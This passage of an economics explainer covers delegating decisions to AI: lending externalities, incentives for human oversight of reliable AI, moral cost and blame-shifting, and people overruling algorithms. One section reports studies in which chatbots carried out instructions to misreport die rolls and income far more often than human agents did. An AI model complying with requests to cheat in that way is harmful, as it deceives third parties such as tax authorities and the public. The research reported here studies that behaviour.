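- to the lender: 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 50 = +6.4
- to society: 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 200 = −2.6

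The lender makes money on any loan with a repayment chance above 83.3 percent, but society benefits only if the chance is above 95.2 percent.

Better prediction sometimes helps both the lender and society. Suppose new software separates 100 such applicants into 80 with a 97.5 percent chance of repaying and 20 with an 80 percent chance. The lender refuses the 20 because it would lose 2 on each. Its profit rises from 640 to 680, and society gains 380 instead of losing 260. But suppose the software instead separates them into 75 applicants at 97 percent and 25 at 85 percent. The lender still approves everyone because it earns 1 on each of the weaker applicants, but society loses 21.5 on each. The lender wouldn't pay for this prediction, because it doesn't change any decision.

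The lender has even less reason to pay for judgment about harm to others. Suppose a default costs other people nothing for half of the borrowers and 300 for the other half, which is still 150 on average, and a loan officer can tell the two groups apart by studying the file. A loan is worth 6.4 to society in the first group and −11.6 in the second, so without the officer's review, society does best if the lender refuses everyone. The review would let the lender approve only the first group, for an average gain of 3.2 per application. That makes it worth up to 3.2 to society but nothing to the lender, which earns 6.4 per loan in either group.

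A tax on defaults wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the government charged the lender 150 for each default, the lender would refuse everyone, including borrowers whose defaults hurt nobody else. The lender still wouldn't pay for the review, because the charge would be the same whether or not a default hurt others. The lender would have a reason to find out whose defaults would hurt others only if the charge matched the actual harm in each case.

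This problem doesn't depend on AI, since loan officers who follow the bank's instructions would approve the same loans. Replacing them makes the outcome worse if some of them would have refused harmful loans even when approving them served the bank's interest, or if cheap software lets the bank make many more loans that each cost society 2.6.

### Formal and real authority

The bank also has to choose who holds the decision. Aghion and Tirole distinguish the formal right to decide from real authority, using a model in which a boss and a subordinate both look for information about possible projects. A boss who can't pay attention to everything often has to accept what the subordinate recommends. This gives the subordinate real authority and a stronger reason to look for information, because what she finds is more likely to determine the choice.

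*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm with an employee and an AI system. The AI has a fixed probability of learning what the options are worth, and when it does, it picks the one the firm likes best. The employee prefers a different option, and her chance of learning what they are worth depends on her effort. Whichever of the two lacks the formal right to decide can still make a recommendation.

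Suppose the firm gets 100 from its own favorite option and 90 from the employee's favorite, and the employee gets half as much from the firm's favorite as from her own. The table uses the paper's payoffs and assumes that the cost of her effort rises with the square of the effort.

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Employee's chance of finding out, if the AI decides | Firm's payoff, if the AI decides | Employee's chance of finding out, if she decides | Firm's payoff, if she decides |
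|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | 90.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 72.5 | 75% | 80.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 | 60% | 86.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 95.2 | 52.5% | 92.4 |

If the AI decides, the employee's information matters only when the AI fails, so she puts in less effort as the AI improves. If she decides, her information always matters, but she puts in less effort than she would without AI because she can fall back on its recommendation. The firm should let her decide until the AI succeeds about 87.5 percent of the time, even though the AI always chooses what the firm wants.

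The firm would do better without AI unless the AI succeeded at least 89 percent of the time. This result assumes that the employee would always find the answer if she worked alone, and that she responds strongly to incentives. If her effort hardly changed, a better AI would always help the firm. But when effort does respond, Athey and colleagues show that a firm may choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even choose one that sometimes recommends options the employee dislikes, so that she does her own research to avoid them.

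Some evidence suggests that people make less effort when AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to a summary from Harvard, recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. That supports the theory's assumption about effort, but it doesn't show that firms with weaker AI hire better people. Athey and colleagues also assume that an employee with no information of her own accepts the AI's recommendation, but people sometimes overrule good predictions.

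An employee can also give up real authority while keeping the formal right to decide. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2018 model, the more cases a person monitors, the less she notices in each. Suppose 10 in every 100 loan files contain a hidden problem, which costs the bank $1,000 on a large loan and $200 on a small one. If an officer checks only 100 large loans, she catches half of the problems and saves $5,000. If she also checks 100 small loans, she catches 30 percent of the problems in each group and saves $3,600. She should leave the small loans to the software, even though she would catch problems that it misses.

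This delegation makes sense for the bank because the loan officer's attention is worth more elsewhere, but it may be more delegation than is good for society. The officer chooses which files to check by how much they could cost the bank, and a mistake on a small loan can harm a borrower's family as much as a mistake on a large one harms the bank.

### Why attention becomes expensive when AI rarely fails

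Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) of the Wharton School identified a related problem that they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A person who oversees a reliable AI spends nearly all her time checking work that is already correct, so an employer has to pay her more to stay attentive as the AI improves (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

Suppose checking a file takes effort that an officer values at $2, and she catches every error if she checks. The bank can't see whether she checks, but it later learns whether the decision was correct and pays her a bonus if it was. If the AI makes errors in 10 percent of files, checking raises her chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to be worth her effort. If the AI makes errors in 1 percent of files, the bonus must be at least $200, and the bank pays it on almost every file because almost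 every decision is correct even without a check.

The table assumes that each uncaught error costs the bank $1,000 and harms nobody else.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per file | Average loss avoided by checking | Does the bank pay for checking? | Is checking worth the officer's $2 of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $100 | yes | yes |
| 5% | $40 | $50 | yes | yes |
| 1% | $200 | $10 | no | yes |
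| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1 | no | no |

A better AI can therefore leave the bank worse off. Reducing the error rate from 10 to 5 percent doubles the bonus the bank must pay, from $20 to $40 per file. The bank is better off than it was at 10 percent only if the error rate falls below 2 percent, because unchecked errors then cost it less than $20 per file. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally limit or delay its use of AI, choose a less reliable system, or rely entirely on AI and accept some failures.

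Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. More complicated bonuses may slow this growth, but the pay needed still has no upper limit as p approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on accuracy and can't be negative.

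### When dropping oversight is efficient

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, dropping oversight is right for both the bank in the example and society, because checking costs $2 of effort and avoids an average loss of only $1. At 1 percent, checking avoids an average loss of $10 for the same $2 of effort, but the bank still drops it because it would have to pay the officer a $200 bonus. Only $2 of that compensates her for effort, and the rest is worker rent, a transfer from the bank to her. The bank therefore drops oversight that society would be better off keeping when the error rate is between 0.2 and about 4.5 percent, even though the bank bears the full cost of every error.

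Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a similar distortion, in which firms replace workers partly to avoid paying them rents. In their model the rent is fixed, but here it grows as AI improves. Colliard and Zhao also find that better AI can raise workers' rents, because projects succeed more often even when the worker makes no effort.

The bank could avoid the rent if it could fine the officer. A fine of $200 for each missed error would make checking worthwhile at a 1 percent error rate, and the bank would have to pay her only $2 per file. But employees have limited savings, and few would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them much more than they earn from the task.

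Yin and colleagues propose the cheaper solution of planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. Suppose the bank plants errors in 5 percent of files and pays slightly more than $40 for each one the officer catches. Checking a file then earns her just over $2 on average, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. If the AI makes errors in 1 percent of files, the bank would spend about $2 per file on bonuses to avoid a loss of $10, so it would keep the oversight.

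Planting errors works only if officers can't tell them from real ones. The bank can alter the AI's output, but the planted errors may look artificial. It can also reuse mistakes that people have already corrected, but a reliable AI produces few of those. The bank must also know the right answer in advance, which is harder for a loan than for a label on a picture. Where planting errors is practical, though, the contracting paradox is a poor reason to abandon oversight.

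Planted errors also don't help if the bank doesn't want to prevent the harm. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 percent, and each error costs the bank $1,000 and other people $3,000. Each check would then avoid an average loss of $4 for $2 of effort, but the bank would save only $1. It would drop oversight even if it could secure the officer's attention by paying her just $2 per check to compensate for her effort.

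A firm can also spend less on oversight by checking selectively. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests automating decisions in which the AI is highly confident and leaving harder cases to people. If an AI made errors in 1 percent of files, all within an identifiable tenth, checking only that tenth would catch every error. Because 10 percent of the checked files would contain errors, the bonus needed for each file checked would fall from $200 to $20. Selective checking fails if the AI is confidently wrong, and Bastani and Cachon's problem is most serious when failures are both rare and unpredictable.

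In these models, the firm can't see how hard people work, whereas *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) studies a firm that can't see which tasks its workers dislike. The firm assigns two kinds of task to workers or a machine, and must keep each worker's burden below a limit that depends on her preferences. To get workers to reveal those preferences, it offers a choice of workloads and lets them exchange one kind of task for the other.

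If the firm knows its workers' preferences fairly well, automating one task makes it cheaper to have people do the other. If it knows little about them, automation can raise the cost of the remaining work, because the firm uses the mix of tasks to get workers to reveal what they prefer. A bank that automated its paperwork might have to spend more to get officers to do the remaining reviews, even if the AI didn't affect their attention. The model is therefore a reason to doubt that automating prediction always makes human judgment cheaper to obtain, but it doesn't show that firms automate too much. It covers tasks, not the right to decide, and its basic version holds wages fixed.

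### Whether judgment stays human

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that AI couldn't infer what people value, beyond simple experiments in closed environments. That assumption no longer describes AI well. Developers now train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, and these chatbots make choices that involve values, such as how bluntly to deliver bad news. Estimating which answer a person would prefer is a form of prediction, so AI can also reduce the effort that some judgment takes.

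In their 2018 paper, the three economists described judgment as uniquely human only for the moment, and asked what would happen when AI learned to predict it. By 2020, Joshua Gans had written the model of authority with Athey and Bryan, in which the AI itself finds out what each option is worth to the firm. Their model still depends on somebody giving the AI the right objective, which they regard as a challenge.

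In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, largely supports the framework but doubts that more data can replace judgment. Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to choose students. The AI may predict applicants' grades well, but the university also wants successful, ethical graduates who improve its reputation over decades, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to those goals. Applicants will also change their behavior once they learn how the system chooses, so past data may be a poor guide to the future.

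This is a good argument against expecting AI to find the right goal in old admissions records, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to people, because admissions officers also lack data on how applicants will respond to a new system. Their advantage would have to come from understanding the university's purpose better or reasoning better about unfamiliar situations, and a more capable AI might do both. People may also lose that advantage if they rarely exercise judgment.

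Prat identifies an incentive problem that remains no matter who exercises the judgment. A university can easily reward its admissions office for choosing students who get high grades, but it may get less of what it wants. Rewarding the office for improving the university's long-term reputation sets a better goal, but success is much harder to measure. Prat argues that as AI makes prediction easier, organizations should put more weight on rewarding good judgment. Otherwise they may give AI the goal that is easiest to measure.

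Making judgment easier wouldn't remove the lender's incentive problem either. An AI trained on the lender's past decisions would learn to ignore the 150 that each default costs other people, because the lender ignored it when making those decisions. A better system might be able to estimate that harm for every borrower with little effort, but the lender would still earn 6.4 on each loan, so it would have no financial reason to use the estimate.

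## Delegating to machines to lower moral cost and shift blame

A lender may refuse some loans that would harm other people, even if it would lose nothing from the harm, because its loan officers would feel guilty or expect blame. Moral cost is the discomfort of looking selfish or dishonest, to oneself or to others. If delegating to a machine lowers that cost, people may use the machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves, even if it is no cheaper or more accurate than they are.

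### Selfish choices made through other people

People already delegate to one another to lower the moral cost of a decision and shift blame. Many of the experiments on this are versions of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides money with a recipient who has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either divided the money themselves or hired an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

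Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegation also shifts punishment. In groups of four, a dictator either chose between two splits of 20 points, each point worth about $2.40, or left the choice to a second player. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave the dictator and the second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

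When the second player made the unfair choice, receivers mostly punished her and punished the dictator very little. Second players chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, so a dictator who delegated earned 6.6 points on average before punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split. Choosing the unfair split directly earned 9 points before punishment, but delegating earned the most after punishment. Dictators who made the unfair choice themselves must therefore have lost more than 2.4 points to punishment on average. Dictators delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't, which suggests that many were trying to avoid blame. When groups played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and receivers didn't learn to punish it more.

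In another version, the dictator could delegate the choice to a computerized die instead of a person. The die had a known 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split. Delegating to the die reduced the blame on the dictator, but less than delegating to a person did. An AI system resembles a person in some ways and a die in others, so this experiment doesn't settle how much delegating to AI would reduce blame.

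A delegate can take blame without having any real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that dictators who made selfish choices through an intermediary were punished less, even when the intermediary couldn't make the outcome fair. But in an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson announced the unfair decision, because of how spokespersons delivered the news.

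### Three ways to make a machine cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating through machines. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per point. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60 cents.

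In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple algorithm in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, and those with access to an algorithm could choose whether to use it. About half did, regardless of the kind of instruction it required. The table shows the share who were honest, which was similar in both studies.

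| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out how. To cheat, someone who writes rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, while someone who sets a goal can leave the details to the machine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who had to spell out every lie, a drop the researchers hadn't expected.

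The 15 percent figure also exaggerates the difference. Only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have appeared honest 14 percent of the time. They weren't choosing at random, though. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, a later experiment by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues with the same dial, 31 percent chose the maximum-profit setting, more than twice the share expected by chance. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern across methods when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

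Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people cheated because they didn't know what the machine would do. They gave some of their 788 participants a preview of the numbers it would report at each setting. Participants with the preview tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for those without it, but cheated just as much. But when the ends of the dial were relabeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share choosing full honesty rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31 to 20 percent.

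One explanation is that setting a profit goal lets people cheat without admitting it to themselves. Another, which doesn't involve a lower moral cost, is that some participants misunderstood the rules and thought the experimenters had given them permission, since seeking profit is normal in a paid experiment. Either explanation could matter in a firm, where managers are far more likely to give software a profit target than to tell it to overcharge customers.

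### Agents that carry out dishonest orders

In another die-roll study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language for a human agent and for an AI chatbot. About 75 percent said they had asked for honest reports, similar to the share when people set rules. There was no evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human agent.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the study with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35 percent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

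The human and AI agents differed much more in whether they obeyed instructions to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, 42 percent of people and 93 percent of GPT-4 agents complied, even though the people earned a bonus for complying. The table shows the results for the tax task.

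| Response to a request to declare nothing | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

The machine was as likely as a person to declare everything. But many people compromised by cheating less than their instructions required, which the machine almost never did.

Replacing human agents with AI can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. In the die-roll task, about 15 in 100 participants asked for full cheating. At the compliance rates above, human agents would carry out about 6 of those 15 requests and GPT-4 about 14. Similarly, if a bank used AI to replace loan officers who had been refusing harmful loans, it could make more of those loans even if its managers felt as guilty as before.

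The compliance results cover GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without any added warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three with 98 percent. All four came out by the end of 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. Newer models may refuse more often, but among these four, the oldest, GPT-4, responded best to warnings against cheating.

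The most effective warning explicitly banned false reports of the die roll and came at the end of the user's own instructions. With more general reminders about honesty, the three newer models still cheated most of the time in that task. A firm would therefore have to anticipate each kind of cheating and ban it separately. It also couldn't rely on the employee who writes the instructions to add the ban, because she may want to cheat.

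People can also delegate by choosing an agent with a known record, as a landlord might choose pricing software because it has raised rents elsewhere. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose among agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

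However, after trying both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 percent of participants in the plain-language studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Whether people feel less responsible

Köbis and colleagues inferred lower moral cost from participants' behavior. They also asked about feelings such as guilt but found no clear pattern in the answers. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that people cheat more when they delegate to machines than that guilt explains the increase.

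Tontrup and Sprigman looked for the motive more directly in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent of participants used it anyway. They gave significantly less than those who didn't.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But people with more generous preferences were more likely to involve it, which makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT merely attracted selfish people. Those who considered ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. To separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of using a computer, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition that replaced ChatGPT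 with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no sign that sharing a decision with a machine relieves guilt more than sharing it with a person. Their 399 participants played a dictator game in which the selfish option gave a dictator 6 points and the recipient 1, while the fair option gave each 5. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or with a computer, and the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

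On a scale from 0 to 100, dictators who shared the decision with a computer felt 2.4 points less responsible for the outcome than those who shared it with a person, and 0.9 points more guilty about the selfish result. Neither difference was statistically significant. Selfish choices were most common when two people decided together and least common when one person decided alone, but those differences weren't significant either.

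However, dictators who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Together, the two comparisons imply that sharing with a computer lowered felt responsibility by about 16 points. The study is therefore evidence that sharing a decision with a computer makes people feel less responsible, by about as much as sharing it with another person does. AI may make a manager feel much less responsible if she used to decide alone, but hardly change how she feels if she already shared the decision with a committee.

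Only about 61 people made active choices in each condition of the study, and the confidence interval for the difference in guilt includes 10 points in either direction. Participants also shared the decision with the computer instead of handing it over, and could always prevent the selfish outcome themselves.

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis offer the most direct challenge to the idea that machines lower moral cost. In a project planned for 3,200 participants, they are comparing people's own choices in four games with the instructions people give to AI systems. First results show that delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, according to RC Trust (2026), their research center in Germany. If delegating lowered the moral cost of selfishness, it should have made people less generous.

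Delegation did reduce cooperation in the other three games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, which firms can also face in the Layoff Trap; the stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too; and the snowdrift game, where each player would like the other to do the work. In all three, the gain from cooperating depends on what the other player does. People may therefore have given selfish instructions because they expected others to be selfish, not because they felt less guilty. Participants were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money, which suggests profit was an important motive.

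### Whether others blame them less

In *Shifting the Blame*, people escaped punishment by delegating to others. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment even more. Its 149 participants solved visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a stranger's payment. The agent was another participant or an algorithm that performed equally well. The stranger could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

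Strangers gave rewards on average even after failures, so lower punishment here means a larger reward. The table shows the average rewards in euros.

| Available agent | Result | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Failure | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Algorithm | Failure | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| Person | Success | 2.03 | 2.09 | 0.07 |
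| Algorithm | Success | 2.38 | 2.70 | 0.32 |

Only the €0.44 difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. The evidence is thin, because they tested the person and algorithm groups separately, and finding a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Decision-makers who used the algorithm also earned €0.32 more after a success, so strangers may have liked the choice to use an algorithm whatever the outcome, rather than forgiving its mistakes.

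Decision-makers didn't measurably exploit the leniency. When the agent was an algorithm, 56 percent delegated, and when it was a person, 46 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators punish real decision-makers who had received advice from an AI system, a person, or neither. Evaluators punished selfish behavior less when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and more when the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment didn't differ between AI and human advice, though evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI than from a person. The study tested advice, not delegation,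 so the decision-makers still made the final choice. Its result is most relevant to firms where a manager signs off on an AI system's recommendation.

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, studied investment decisions made on behalf of someone else. An agent could choose an investment or let an algorithm choose, and the investor then rewarded or penalized the agent. Investors judged both kinds of decision largely by how the investment turned out. Agents did not rely on algorithms more when investors set the reward after seeing the result, which suggests they weren't using algorithms to protect themselves from blame for bad luck.

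Using a machine can even attract blame. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision that affected somebody else. Only 27 percent chose a computer over a person, although the computer copied the way people had behaved. Observers also gave larger rewards to participants who chose a person, whatever the outcome. People who expect that reaction might avoid AI even when it would make better decisions.

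### How lower moral cost widens the wedge

Guilt and fear of blame make a decision-maker count some of the harm to others as if it were her own cost, much as a Pigouvian tax does. Consider again the loans that earn the lender 10 if the borrower repays, while a default costs the lender 50 and other people 150. Suppose a loan officer counts a share m of the harm to others. She approves a loan if the chance of repayment is above

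(50 + 150m) / (60 + 150m)

| Share of harm to others that she counts | Lowest repayment chance she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 94.4% |
| 100% (best for society) | 95.2% |
| 150% | 96.5% |

An officer who counts 80 percent of the harm refuses an applicant with a 94 percent chance of repaying. Suppose she instead sets a profit goal for lending software, and doing so makes her count only 50 percent of the harm. The software approves the loan, which costs society 2.6 on average. The wedge has widened even though the software costs no less than she does and predicts no better. Equalizing the taxes on software and labor wouldn't correct this, because the cause isn't a difference in price. Charging the lender for the harm, through a tax or legal liability, would correct it.

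Lower moral cost can also narrow the wedge. If people blame the officer for every default but never for refusing a good applicant, she may act as if defaults did 150 percent of the harm they really do. She would then refuse someone with a 96 percent chance of repaying, though that loan would benefit society by 1.6 on average. Software that relieved some of her fear of blame would lead to better decisions. None of the experiments measures how much of the harm people count to begin with, so we can't tell from them whether counting less of it would hurt society.

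Many of the experiments also involve transfers. The unfair split in *Shifting the Blame* moves 8 points from the receivers to the other two players and leaves the total at 20, so nothing is lost by the benchmark of total income. Kirchkamp and Strobel's selfish option, however, reduces the total from 15 points to 13 when two dictators share the decision.

Blame can also cause over-delegation in the private sense, when a manager protects herself at her employer's expense. Suppose 10 percent of a manager's decisions fail and 12 percent of an AI system's do, and each failure costs the firm $1,000. Using the AI then costs the firm an average of $20 more per decision. But suppose the manager loses $500 in bonuses when her own decision fails and only $300 when the AI's does. She will delegate, because that cuts her expected loss per decision from $50 to $36.

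She may instead delegate too little if she expects more blame for the AI's failures than for her own. If the AI fails only 8 percent of the time but each failure costs her $700, her expected loss from delegating is $56. She keeps the decision herself, although delegating would save the firm $20. A firm could avoid both problems by holding her equally responsible for failures whether she or the AI made the decision.

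### From laboratory stakes to firms

The stakes in these experiments were small. Full cheating in the die-roll task earned an extra 25 cents, and recipients of the $10 in Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment were strangers. A manager deciding on layoffs or loans may know the people she could hurt, and may risk her career. If her guilt were stronger, delegating to a machine could relieve more of it, but larger sums would also give her more reason to check what the machine does.

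Firms also differ from individuals because they already divide responsibility among many people. One person sets the target, another designs the policy, and a third applies it. If these people already feel little responsibility, adding software may not reduce it much further. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A written instruction to cheat could make a manager easier to blame, although a profit target might not.

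Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that firms value being able to shift blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement from the McShane Group, a consultancy for troubled companies, which said that an interim executive could make unpopular decisions and then leave, taking the resentment with them. The advertisement shows that at least one firm expected customers to pay for this, though not how many clients hire interim executives for that reason. The service also uses people rather than machines.

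Köbis and colleagues also describe a ride-sharing algorithm that prompted drivers to relocate in order to create artificial shortages and raise fares. They also cite the US Department of Justice's lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over alleged price-fixing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds that German gas stations have come under scrutiny for pricing algorithms that appeared to follow nearby competitors' prices.

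These cases show how a profit goal can lead software to harm customers, but they don't explain why managers adopted it. A landlord might use pricing software because it raises rents, even if he feels as guilty as he would setting them himself. To separate the profit motive from the desire to feel less guilty, researchers could compare how firms treated similar customers or tenants before and after handing the decision to software. They would also have to account for better predictions, because more accurate demand estimates could raise rents even if landlords cared about their tenants as much as before.

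## Managers, judges and doctors who overrule better algorithms

Wanting to avoid guilt or blame can make people delegate too readily. But managers, judges and doctors also overrule algorithms that predict better than they do. If a hiring manager ends up with worse employees as a result, her firm is delegating too little by its own standard, whereas a judge's worse decisions harm the public.

### Hiring managers and the applicants they rejected

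Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could overrule them. According to an early abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test in stages at 131 locations. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* puts the sample at 300,000 hires.

Researchers can't check the managers' decisions by comparing the people they hired against the test's advice with the people they turned down, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Most research on human override has this selection problem, since researchers usually see outcomes only for applicants who were hired or defendants who were released.

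Hoffman and colleagues got around this problem by comparing managers instead of applicants. If managers overrule the test because they know something it misses, those who overrule it more should get better employees. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more got worse employees on average.

The study didn't assign managers to locations at random. Some managers may have seemed to ignore the test because the highest-scoring applicants turned down their offers. The result is an average, so some of the exceptions may have been good decisions.

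### Judges who decide on bail

US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, largely by predicting who will miss a court date or commit another crime. Defendants held in jail can do neither, so there is a severe selection problem because researchers can't observe what those defendants would have done if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The remaining 80 were all actually released, so their later behavior is known. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better.

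According to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, this kind of comparison implies that the jail population could fall by 40 percent without an increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges treat noise as useful information.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who were given an algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 18 percent of all recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

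A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85 percent of defendants, they estimate how many of the 85 percent whom the algorithm ranks safest would break the rules if released. Some of those people were jailed, so their behavior on release can't be observed, and the estimate relies most on judges who released nearly everyone in that group. Cases were assigned to judges close to randomly, so those judges' defendants should resemble everyone else's. A line fitted across all the judges then estimates the share who would break the rules if a judge released the whole group.

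On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Without the random assignment, the same data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

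The best judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to recent cases. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant accused of committing a serious violent felony while on release, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

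Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues' estimates are generally too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best judges and let only them overrule the algorithm.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

Hospital records have a selection problem too, because doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by having five experienced chest specialists assess each of 324 past patients and treating their average opinion as the correct answer. Then 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from the same set using chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history.

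The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their assessments 4 percent closer to the specialists' answer.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which a radiologist adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

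Someone who weighed independent evidence correctly would use 1 for both numbers. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a condition, and the AI's prediction justifies raising that to 90 percent. At a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to about 64 percent.

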